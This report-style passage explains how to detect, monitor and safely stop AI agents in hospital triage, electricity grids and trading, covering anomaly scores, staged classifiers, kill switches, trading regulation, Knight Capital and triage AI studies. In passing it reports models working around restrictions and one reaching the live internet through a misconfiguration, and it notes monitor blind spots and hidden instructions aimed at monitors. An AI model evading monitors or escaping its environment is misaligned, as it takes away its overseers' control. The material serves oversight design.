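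Fixed rules can also check the agent's work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested two such rules on agents whose tasks ended in a numerical total. One recalculated the total from the agent's tool results, and the other checked that the agent had made every required tool call. Together they caught 96% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. This result depends on tasks with an answer that a program can recalculate. A hospital has no formula for the correct urgency level, but it could require a successful medication lookup before the agent sets one. That rule would have caught the error in trace T-4471.

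Anomaly detection needs no list of forbidden actions. The monitor learns from healthy runs what normally happens next, then measures how far each new step departs from that prediction. Because a slow deterioration may never produce one startling step, Dubey adds up the departures in a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

S(t) is the running score after step t, z(t) is how unusual that step was compared with healthy runs, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 2. If every step is mildly unusual, with z(t) at 0.8, S(t) rises by 0.3 each time and sets off the alarm at the seventh step, although no single step would have. In a healthy run, z(t) is below k for most steps, so S(t) keeps falling back to zero.

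The monitor caught between 48% and 100% of cases where an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the set of real agent runs. It caught at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document, presumably because an agent working normally from the wrong document looks much like one working from the right document.

Dubey also found that a monitor calibrated on one language model and applied to another raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and could barely tell failed runs from healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model largely fixed this. A hospital whose provider replaces the model may therefore have to collect new healthy runs before it can trust the monitor's alerts again.

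In a collection of agent runs from another research group, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, and the monitor detected none of those. A running score takes time to build up, so it is better at catching a gradual decline in triage than a single disastrous trade.

An AI monitor is a second model that reads the agent's messages and actions and judges whether something is wrong. It can assess meaning, such as whether a headline supports the trade the agent based on it. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on about 5% of healthy cases. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which corrupted content had entered the agent's working material, all of which the anomaly monitor caught. Newer models may well do better, but these results support using both kinds of monitor,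 since each made up for a weakness in the other.

AI monitors can also follow a series of actions that each look harmless alone. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI built after a long-running model had repeatedly worked around its restrictions. The monitor reviews everything the model has done in a session and can pause it until the user decides what to do. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions but still missed some minor ones. An AI monitor also shares the weaknesses of other language models. For example, a document with hidden instructions for the agent may contain some for the monitor too.

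### Staged monitoring and what it costs

Running an AI monitor on every action takes a lot of compute. Staged monitoring uses a check that needs little compute on every action, and a more intensive check only on the actions that the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute to discard most of the candidates.

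If every action gets a cheap check costing c₁, and the share f that it flags also gets an expensive check costing c₂, the average cost per action is c₁ + f × c₂. With invented prices of 0.01 cents and 1 cent, and 5% of actions flagged, the average is 0.06 cents. Running the expensive check on every action would cost about 17 times as much.

The saving means that some failures are missed, because the second check examines only the actions that the first one flags. If the first stage flags 90% of failures and the second recognises 90% of those, together they catch 81%. Operators can set the first stage to flag more actions, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check. They can also send the second stage a random sample of the actions that the first passed. OpenAI sends 5%, according to NDTV Profit. A sample of that size will contain only about one in 20 of the failures that the first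 stage missed, but operators can use it to estimate the total.

The most widely quoted cost figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its constitutional classifiers screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In the first generation, one classifier checked the user's messages and another checked the model's answers. Sharma and colleagues applied a cost per token to a random sample of queries to Anthropic's chatbot and estimated that the two classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

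*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged successor. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes, so running it takes almost no extra computing. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. The whole system used 3.5% as much extra computing as the team's version of the older system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1% of computing.

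The fall from 23.7% to about 1% is real progress, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because each is a percentage of the cost of running a different guarded model. The 1% applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4, which was not the model used for the earlier figure. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage when the model it guards costs more to run.

Staging also accounted for only part of the saving. Cunningham and colleagues first built a version with two ordinary classifiers in sequence, which used 5.4 times less compute than a single classifier that read whole conversations. A threefold reduction came from using a more efficient classifier model. The first stage used about 77% of this version's compute because it had to read everything. Replacing it with the probe cut total compute by a further factor of about eight.

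Anthropic tested how well its system resisted people seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness in the final system. That is good evidence for the design, but it doesn't show whether a probe could recognise an under-triaged patient or a reckless trade. A probe also needs access to the model's internal computations, which a hospital that rents its model usually lacks. The hospital would have to ask the provider to run the probe or rely on what it can observe from outside.

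For agents, the extra computing needed for monitoring may be closer to OpenAI's figure. In August 2026, the company estimated that its staged monitoring of agents in training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, with large differences between tasks. That system examines tool use and long sequences of actions, and it covers models with dangerous hacking skills. A deployer with a simpler agent could probably use less computing for monitoring.

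Srikumar and Nguyen argue that engineering budgets currently determine how much monitoring companies do, and advise companies to base it on risk instead. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI with authors from companies and universities, bases monitoring on how serious and how reversible a failure would be, much as Haufe does. It also takes into account what the agent's design allows it to do, such as keep a memory between sessions. By these criteria, the grid agent that takes actions would need heavy monitoring, and a tool that summarises maintenance reports would need little. The budget must also cover the staff who review the alerts.

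### How to stop an agent safely

Stopping an agent can cause harm in financial markets, as it can in triage and on the grid. When the trading agent stops and its orders are cancelled, the firm still owns everything the agent bought, and the price may keep falling.

A rough calculation shows when to stop an agent on an uncertain alert. Let p be the probability that the alert is genuine, H the harm that an immediate stop would prevent if it is, and C the harm that the stop itself causes. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/H. If a stop would cost the trading firm $5,000 in lost business but prevent a $1 million loss from a real failure, the firm should stop the agent even if the chance of a real failure is only 1%. If the grid agent is halfway through a switching sequence, C may be nearly as large as H, in which case the operator should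 be almost certain that the alert is genuine before interrupting the agent.

On the grid, it is better to decide beforehand where a sequence of actions can stop. Suppose the agent has to connect a second line before it disconnects the first. It can stop safely before, between or after these steps, but if it reverses them, homes may lose power in between. For each step, engineers can specify whether an interrupted agent should hold, finish or go back. A conventional program should carry out that instruction, because the agent itself may have failed.

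Rolling back an agent is easy only when it has changed nothing outside itself. When an agent triggered an alert, Dubey returned it to the last point at which it had gathered facts and let it continue. This recovered 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agents simply tried again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The method could help an advisory agent that is still drafting its proposal. After an agent has bought shares, however, rolling back its working memory would make matters worse by erasing its record of the purchase.

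A stop also has to reach everything the agent has started, including sub-agents, scheduled tasks and orders waiting in another system. It is safer to cancel the agent's credentials at the exchange, the queue system or the grid control system than to tell the agent to stop. With the credentials cancelled, the receiving system refuses further commands even if the agent's software no longer responds.

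The fallback must not depend on whatever caused the failure. A second AI agent that runs on the same model, or reads the same faulty records system, may fail at the same time. The fallback also needs enough capacity. Suppose the triage agent assesses 30 patients an hour and a nurse can assess 12. One nurse would fall another 18 patients behind every hour, so the hospital needs three nurses it can call at short notice. The nurses need a list of the patients the agent has already assessed, with those assessments marked as unreliable, and they need to have practised taking over while the agent was working normally.

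If staff restart the agent as soon as the alarm clears, it may meet the same input and repeat the mistake. A separate rule for restarts should require a named person to confirm first that somebody has found the cause or limited the agent so that it cannot do the same damage again.

### Constraining agents instead of monitoring them

Because failures are hard to detect and stopping an agent is risky, it may seem wiser to build agents that cannot do much harm. Srikumar and Nguyen call this a reasonable objection to their own case for monitoring. On this view, developers should rely on limiting an agent's abilities and on sandboxes, which are closed environments that cut the agent off from other systems. For example, an advisory grid agent with read-only access cannot open a switch, so operators would not have to detect a harmful command or risk an emergency stop.

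Srikumar and Nguyen reply that constraints work only if their designers can predict the failures, and that monitoring is meant to catch the ones they can't. A case from September 2026 supports their argument. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training at OpenAI used a network configuration mistake to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training was still running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) advises against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and the company now combines it with monitoring in most settings.

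The reply is convincing about sandboxes, but monitors also miss some failures. A fixed limit, whether engineers call it a constraint or a monitor, catches only failures that somebody foresaw. An anomaly detector misses a new kind of failure if it looks like normal work.

A constraint lowers the rate of harm, while monitoring shortens the time it continues. Suppose the trading firm's software had refused any increase in the position limit, so that the agent's misjudgement cost $2,000 per second instead of $20,000. The firm would have lost $96,000 during the same 48-second response. If it could bear a loss of $100,000, it would have had 50 seconds, just enough for a person to decide, instead of five.

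Constraints are less useful in triage. The agent must be able to assign level 3, because many patients belong there, and no permission setting can distinguish a correct level 3 from a wrong one. The hospital could require a nurse's approval before the agent places anyone with chest pain below level 2. This rule would have helped the man in trace T-4471, but not a patient with an equally dangerous symptom that the rule didn't cover.

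## What does monitoring a trading agent require?

Trading firms already have to check orders before sending them, watch their algorithms in real time and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Regulators wrote these rules for programs with fixed instructions, in some cases after such programs caused expensive accidents. The rules cover a trading agent's orders fairly well, but much less of the decisions behind those orders.

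### From strategy to exchange

The table follows one order through a high-frequency trading firm in the EU. The agent in this example changes only the settings of the fast program that posts the firm's offers.

| Stage | Existing check | Existing record | What the agent makes necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads news, prices and holdings | None | None | A record of the inputs, model version and output |
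| It changes a setting, such as the position limit | Review of material changes | Who made and approved the change, when, and what it was | A check that can keep up with several changes a minute |
| The fast program creates an order | Testing before deployment | Order details and a code for the responsible person or algorithm | A link from the order to the agent's setting |
| The order reaches the firm's last gateway | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages | Authorisation, if staff release a blocked order | Limits that the agent cannot change |
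| The exchange accepts and matches the order | The exchange's own controls | The exchange's order and trade data | Nothing new |
| The firm learns of the trade | Real-time monitoring of its exposure | Comparison of the firm's logs with the exchange's data | A way to trace losses to one of the agent's decisions |

### Why the agent works above the fastest loop

A market maker has to change its offers as soon as the market moves, or faster traders will trade with it at the old price. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), which contains the EU's clock rules for trading, notes that high-frequency trading can produce several thousand orders per second. Its annexes (European Commission, 2025) have a separate category for exchanges that process and acknowledge an order within one millisecond. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so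 a considered answer often takes a second or more. Even a model that answered in 50 milliseconds would take at least 50 times as long as such an exchange.

An agent is therefore more likely to direct the fast program than to replace it. If the agent adjusts the program's settings, a monitor can compare each new value with an approved range. If the agent chooses between strategies that staff have tested, the monitor needs a list of those strategies and the market conditions that suit each one. New code written by the agent is the hardest to check, because it can do things that no range or list covers.

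If the agent chooses a wrong setting, the fast program applies it to every order it sends, which may be thousands before the agent makes its next decision.

This division of labour also leaves the agent within the scope of the trading rules. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer determines an order's timing, price, quantity or any other parameter except where to send it. Requiring a trader to authorise every order does not exempt the firm. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm carries out the trade. As ESMA (2026) said on publication, the briefing is non-binding, but it guides how national regulators interpret rules that do bind firms.

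### What the EU requires

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), usually called RTS 6, contains the main rules. Before an order leaves the firm, automatic controls must check it against a permitted price range and maximum values and volumes. Another control limits the number of messages the firm sends to the exchange. The firm must also count how often a strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm chooses these limits, so a careless firm can formally comply while setting limits too loose to protect it.

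RTS 6 also requires a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately at every exchange. To do this selectively, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader is responsible for each order. A trading agent needs a broader kill switch, because cancelling orders does not stop the agent from changing more settings. A separate article requires a plan for managing the remaining positions and a way to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

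EU law requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor a firm's algorithms while it is trading. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Exchanges have the same limit for their own monitoring, according to their rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. At the loss rate of $20,000 per second used earlier, the example firm would lose $100,000 in five seconds. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the law sets no time limit for deciding what to do, which was by far the longest part of the delay in the earlier example.

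The rules on changing software fit an agent less well. Someone designated by senior management must review each material change in advance, and the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. ESMA's definition of a material change covers any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour or risk, including new risk thresholds, retraining and a change of outside provider. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, much like the nine increases of 30% described earlier.

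Programmers usually change a conventional algorithm by releasing a new version, so the reviewer has something definite to examine. The example agent changes the firm's behaviour several times a minute. If every adjustment counts as material, a person has to review each one and the agent can only propose changes. But the agent could transform the strategy without any review if no adjustment counts. A sensible compromise would be to test and approve a range of settings beforehand, cap the total change in a day, and treat anything beyond those limits as material. Supervisors would still have to accept this reading of "material".

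If a firm rents its model, the provider may change it without asking. RTS 6 holds the firm fully responsible for software it buys, and ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend trading without the provider's consent. The firm therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version and gives it time to test any new version.

ESMA's briefing came from its 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which followed a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. The review found that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA now distinguishes hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override or avoid by splitting up an order, from soft blocks, which warn a trader but let the order through on confirmation. It recommends making confirmation take some effort, such as entering the order again. A person should decide whether an agent's soft-blocked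 order goes through, because a person may notice a mistake while re-entering the order, whereas an agent can resubmit it at once without reconsidering it.

### Order records and clocks

Under RTS 6, high-frequency trading firms must record the details of each order immediately after submitting it and keep them for five years. The record includes the price, the quantity and a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision.

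The EU recently updated the rules for the clocks behind these records. The new regulation is listed in A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025), and its articles on clocks have applied since 2 March 2026. A high-frequency trading firm's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, by at most 100 microseconds, or a ten-thousandth of a second. The previous limit was the same, according to the table in *Time-stamping and business clocks synchronisation under MiFID II*, but firms must now record times in steps of 0.1 microseconds or finer, down from one microsecond.

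The extra digit mainly helps to put events from the same clock in order. It does not make the clock more accurate, so two firms' records still establish the order of events only when their times differ by more than 200 microseconds, twice the permitted error. The European Commission also requires firms to document the exact point in their systems where they apply the timestamp, and to review the arrangement every year. The location matters because a time taken when the program creates an order differs from one taken when the order leaves the building.

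These limits apply to reportable events such as orders. Reading a headline is presumably not a reportable event, so the firm would have to set its own standard for the agent's log.

### Knight Capital

In the best-documented failure of automated trading, Knight Capital had controls, warnings and attentive staff but still took most of an hour to stop. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

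Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

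In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

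Orders with the flag began to arrive on the morning of 1 August. Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and included the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

The flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, and Power Peg had no counter to stop it. The router sent millions of child orders from 212 parent orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a large position building as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when volume was high and could not block orders. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from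 the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million on them. Its trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The loss averages about $170,000 per second over the 45 minutes. The true rate varied, because the failed repair made things worse and the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight could close its positions. Staff noticed the position almost immediately, but they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. If a program had disconnected it after five seconds, the loss at the average rate would have been about $850,000.

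Knight had a suitable limit, a maximum position of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate of accumulation, the account passed the limit in less than a second.

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, are clearly wrong in price or size, or look like duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. Unlike RTS 6, the rule sets no time limit for alerts. Knight paid $12 million, far less than its trading loss, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

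Several of Knight's weaknesses could recur with an agent. Knight checked orders entering its router but had no adequate control to compare the orders leaving it with those that had entered. ESMA now expects firms to apply value and volume limits to both parent and child orders, because a series of small orders can pass every individual check and still add up to far too much. An agent's settings can also reach some servers and not others, so each server should report which version it is using, and a mismatch should stop trading.

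Knight also had a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A firm would repeat this mistake if its agent misread a takeover headline and it only added a sentence about takeovers to the agent's prompt.

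### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

Knight's investigators had to understand one firm's software, but those who investigated the crash of 6 May 2010, two years earlier, had to reconstruct the behaviour of an entire market. US share prices collapsed that day and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 1,000 points at its lowest, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes before, some at one cent a share.

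The staffs of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, took almost five months to publish their joint findings. They gave a central role to a program that a large investor had used to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose, and the program sold faster into a falling market.

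The reconstruction was slow because the evidence was scattered. The same shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, which kept records in different formats and had no common way of identifying customers. The futures traded in Chicago under a different regulator. The finished account was also incomplete. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom the joint report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, in order to mislead other traders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but experts still disagree about how much it contributed to the crash.

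In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that follows each order for US shares and listed options from its creation to its execution or cancellation. This solves much of the problem of scattered records, but brokers have until the next morning to report, so the records help investigators but arrive too late for anyone trying to stop an agent. The plan that the SEC approved in 2016 also allows brokers' clocks to be off by 50 milliseconds, 500 times the EU limit for high-frequency traders. If two brokers' orders are less than a tenth of a second apart, their records may therefore not show which came first.

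The database does not include futures, so the $4.1 billion sale would still be missing. In February 2025, the SEC exempted brokers from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers to the database, so investigators who need those details have to ask the broker.

### What order records leave out

Suppose the example agent has misread the takeover headline and raised the position limit tenfold. The order records would show which shares the firm bought, when, at what price and on which exchange, but not the headline or the change to the limit a few seconds earlier. The field for the investment decision holds a code of at most 50 characters for an algorithm. Whether that code identifies the agent or the fast program, it does not give the model version, the prompt or what the agent had read.

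This omission matters less with a conventional algorithm, because investigators can rerun it. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to replay past orders and trades when they look for manipulation, but replaying an agent's orders does not reproduce the decision that led to them.

Hard limits stop losses whatever caused them, which is a good reason for a trading firm to put them in place before paying for detailed logs of every decision. But the firm still needs to know what caused a loss before it restarts the agent.

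Some offences also depend on purpose. Traders often cancel orders for legitimate reasons, so a record of cancelled orders does not by itself prove spoofing. The case against Sarao drew on emails in which he asked programmers to modify his trading software. For an agent, the closest equivalents are its instructions, its inputs and the reasoning it wrote down, though that reasoning may be incomplete.

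The missing link is easy to add. Each time the agent changes the settings, the firm's software can give the new settings a number, and the fast program can record that number with every order in the firm's own log. If the tenfold limit belongs to settings number 3187, an investigator can start from any order marked 3187 and find the trace of the decision behind it. This works even if the agent's clock is less accurate than the trading system's, and exchanges don't have to change their formats. The trace still needs the fields of the minimum record described earlier.

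### What FINRA has said about agents

In December 2025, FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 suggested that US brokers using generative AI might store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the results (FINRA, 2025). According to the law firm Debevoise (2025), this was the first of these annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents.

The risks FINRA listed include agents that exceed the authority their user intended to give them, and general-purpose agents that lack the knowledge a specialised task requires. FINRA also warned of badly designed rewards. For example, a market-making agent rewarded only for trading volume could narrow the gap between its buying and selling prices until the firm loses money on every trade. FINRA advised firms to consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where a person should approve its actions,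 how to track its decisions and how to restrict its behaviour.

FINRA followed this in January 2026 with Ruppert's observations, cited earlier. Ruppert adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision relies on. An experienced trader, for example, might doubt a surprising headline that only one news service has carried, even without a rule. Ruppert also lists agents that monitor trading for manipulation, so one agent may soon be checking another's work. The firm would then need evidence that the two do not make the same mistakes.

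Both documents state that they create no new requirements. Keeping a record of an agent's prompts is therefore only a suggestion, though FINRA's general rules on supervision and record-keeping apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA asks the right questions but leaves each firm to answer them, and it sets no limit on how long an agent may take to stop.

### A layered design for the example agent

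The existing controls meet most of the firm's needs close to the exchange. The main additions belong between the agent and the fast program.

| Layer | What it does | Time it can take | Do trading rules already require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Let the agent propose settings, but give it no exchange credentials and no access to hard limits | Set in advance | Partly |
| Settings gate | Compares each proposal with the approved range and the day's total change, and holds exceptions for a trader | A few seconds | No |
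| Order controls | Check price, size, message rate and the firm's total exposure just before the exchange | Microseconds | Yes |
| Loss monitor | Reads trades from the exchange, and stops the agent and cancels orders at a preset loss | One or two seconds | Partly |
| AI monitor | Compares the agent's decisions with the news and data it used | Seconds to minutes | No |
| Trader and risk officer | Can each stop the agent, and must agree before it restarts | Minutes | Partly |

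Suppose the agent reads the headline and proposes to raise the position limit from 50,000 to 500,000 shares. The approved maximum is 75,000, so the settings gate holds the proposal. A trader opens the article and sees that it concerns another company with a similar name, and the firm has lost nothing. If the takeover had been real, the firm would have missed a few minutes of trading, which is acceptable for a change this large.

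Suppose an engineer enters the wrong maximum and the gate doesn't block the change. The order controls still cap the position at a separate ceiling of 150,000 shares, which only the risk function can change. If the price falls sharply before the position reaches that ceiling, the loss monitor limits the damage. Detecting the loss takes two seconds and cancelling the orders takes one, so at the earlier rate the firm would lose about $60,000.

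The fast program's fallback is to return to the last settings a person approved. A trader decides how quickly to sell the shares, since selling everything at once could push the price down further.

This protection depends on the layers failing separately. If the settings gate and the order controls read their limits from the same file, one typing error disables both. The loss monitor should take its data from the exchange, because a faulty trading program may also misreport its position. The monitor also has to keep up on a busy day, which Knight's screen did not. RTS 6 requires firms to test their trading systems and controls every year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and that test should include the new layers.

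The firm can also limit its risk while it learns how the agent behaves. Before deploying any trading algorithm, EU firms must set limits on the number of securities it trades, its orders, its positions and the exchanges it uses. The agent could start with one heavily traded share, with a trader approving every change. The firm could loosen these limits as evidence accumulates and tighten them again whenever the model changes.

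The design is weakest against behaviour that stays within every limit. An agent told to increase profits might find that placing large orders and then cancelling them moves the price in its favour. That could amount to market manipulation, even though nobody asked for it, and the loss monitor would not flag it because the agent is making money. EU firms must run automated surveillance for manipulation, but the alerts can arrive as late as the next trading day. The AI monitor might detect the pattern sooner if it has access to the cancelled orders as well as the agent's explanation of its strategy.

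## What does monitoring a triage agent require?

A hospital can't tell right away whether a triage agent has assigned a patient the right urgency level, whereas a trading firm can read its losses from the exchange within seconds. Evidence about the triage decision may come days later or not at all, and the decision itself can affect that evidence.

### Triage levels

Many emergency departments sort patients into five levels. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes two widely used systems. Under the Emergency Severity Index, common in the United States, a nurse considers how urgent the patient's condition is and how many tests and treatments they will probably need. Under the Manchester Triage System, used in Europe, the nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's complaint and assigns one of five colours.

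Hong Kong's public hospitals aim to see patients at triage level 1 immediately, level 2 within 10 minutes, level 3 within 30, level 4 within 120 and level 5 within 180, according to Wong's *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. Under those targets, a patient who belongs at level 2 but whom the agent places at level 4 could wait almost two hours longer. The agent can't avoid this by rating everyone as urgent, because over-triage takes up beds and doctors that sicker patients need.

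### Why errors are hard to see

A hospital can judge a triage decision by asking experts or by waiting to see what happens to the patient. Wong's study did both. Two senior nurses reviewed each case without knowing the original triage level and saw only what was available at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. This kind of review is a fair test of the decision, but it takes staff time, and experts can all miss the same thing.

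Outcomes such as death or a transfer to intensive care are less subjective, but data on them arrive late and are incomplete. A patient who goes home and collapses may be taken to another hospital, and the first hospital may never find out. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review of medical AI in general, notes that hospitals often get the correct answers late or not at all.

The agent's decision also changes the outcome. Suppose two patients arrive with the same heart problem. The agent gives one of them level 2, a doctor treats her within ten minutes, and she goes home the next day. The other gets level 4, waits two hours and ends up in intensive care. Someone who looks only at outcomes would see the agent's error with the second patient but might also conclude that the first never needed level 2.

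The hospital can avoid part of this problem by running the agent silently before it goes live. The agent assigns levels that nobody sees while nurses triage as usual, so its decisions can't affect the patients' care, although the nurses' decisions still do. Once the agent is live, a nurse can assess a random sample of patients before seeing the agent's level. It makes sense to draw most of that sample from patients at levels 3 to 5, where under-triaged critical patients will be.

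### What studies of AI triage have found

Wong's study, published in January 2026, is among the more careful tests of a language model in triage. It tested a system that used DeepSeek-V3 and looked up passages from the Hong Kong guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 past visits. The system chose the same triage level as the experts in 80% of 236 real cases, compared with 54% for the same model without the lookups. With the levels grouped into three bands, the system under-triaged only three patients.

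The researchers also had follow-up data for 226 of the cases. Of 130 patients whose illness turned out to be serious, the system had recognised 124 and the nurses on duty 117. The result is promising, but the system still missed six, so how safe it looks depends on what it is measured against. The study used notes that nurses at one hospital had already written, so it did not test whether a language model can question a frightened patient and get the important facts, which is half of the example agent's job.

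Boğa tested Infermedica, an AI tool that chooses its questions as it goes. Nurses at a hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 adults with Infermedica and 6,000 with each of the two conventional systems. Complications occurred in 4.4% of the Infermedica group and 10.3% of the Manchester group, and the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica. These differences are surprisingly large for a change in how nurses sort patients. The study lasted 23 days and excluded patients with unstable vital signs, for whom under-triage is most dangerous. Its written definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, which is presumably a drafting error but weakens confidence in the study.

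The largest body of data comes from TriageGO, which is a set of conventional machine-learning models, not an agent. It uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival to predict the risk of critical illness, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. It uses those risks to recommend a triage level, with an explanation, and the nurse decides which level to assign.

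*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compared 83,404 emergency department visits before the introduction of an AI triage tool with 91,244 afterwards. Three departments in one US health system adopted the tool at different times between 2021 and 2023, and the study covered 180 days before and 180 days after adoption at each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
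| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

After adjusting for other influences, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool. The staggered introduction makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the change, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, as the researchers acknowledge. Levin and colleagues list four of the eight authors as employees of Danaher Diagnostics or Radiometer, which belong to the group that sells TriageGO.

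The most interesting result for monitoring is the large shift towards low urgency, which probably helped many patients through the department faster. But if the tool had also sent some seriously ill patients to levels 4 and 5, a hospital couldn't tell from the share of patients at each level or the median stay. It would have to follow up the patients assigned to those levels.

Agents in follow-up care, chronic disease management and administration already talk to patients without a nurse present. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes one whose developers had clinicians test it before release, in an evaluation of about 307,000 interactions. The rate of errors that could have killed a patient was 0.05% in the first version and 0.00% in later ones.

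A triage agent that makes no errors in testing may still make them in use. If testers find no errors in n interactions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true error rate is about 3/n. After 10,000 interactions without an error, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or about one potentially fatal error a month in a department with 100 arrivals a day. Clinicians who play patients in tests may also describe their symptoms more clearly than real patients do.

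### A tool that hundreds of hospitals used before anyone checked it independently

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how long poor performance can go unnoticed. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a regularly updated risk score and can alert staff when the score is high.

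*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the study found 63%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the findings.

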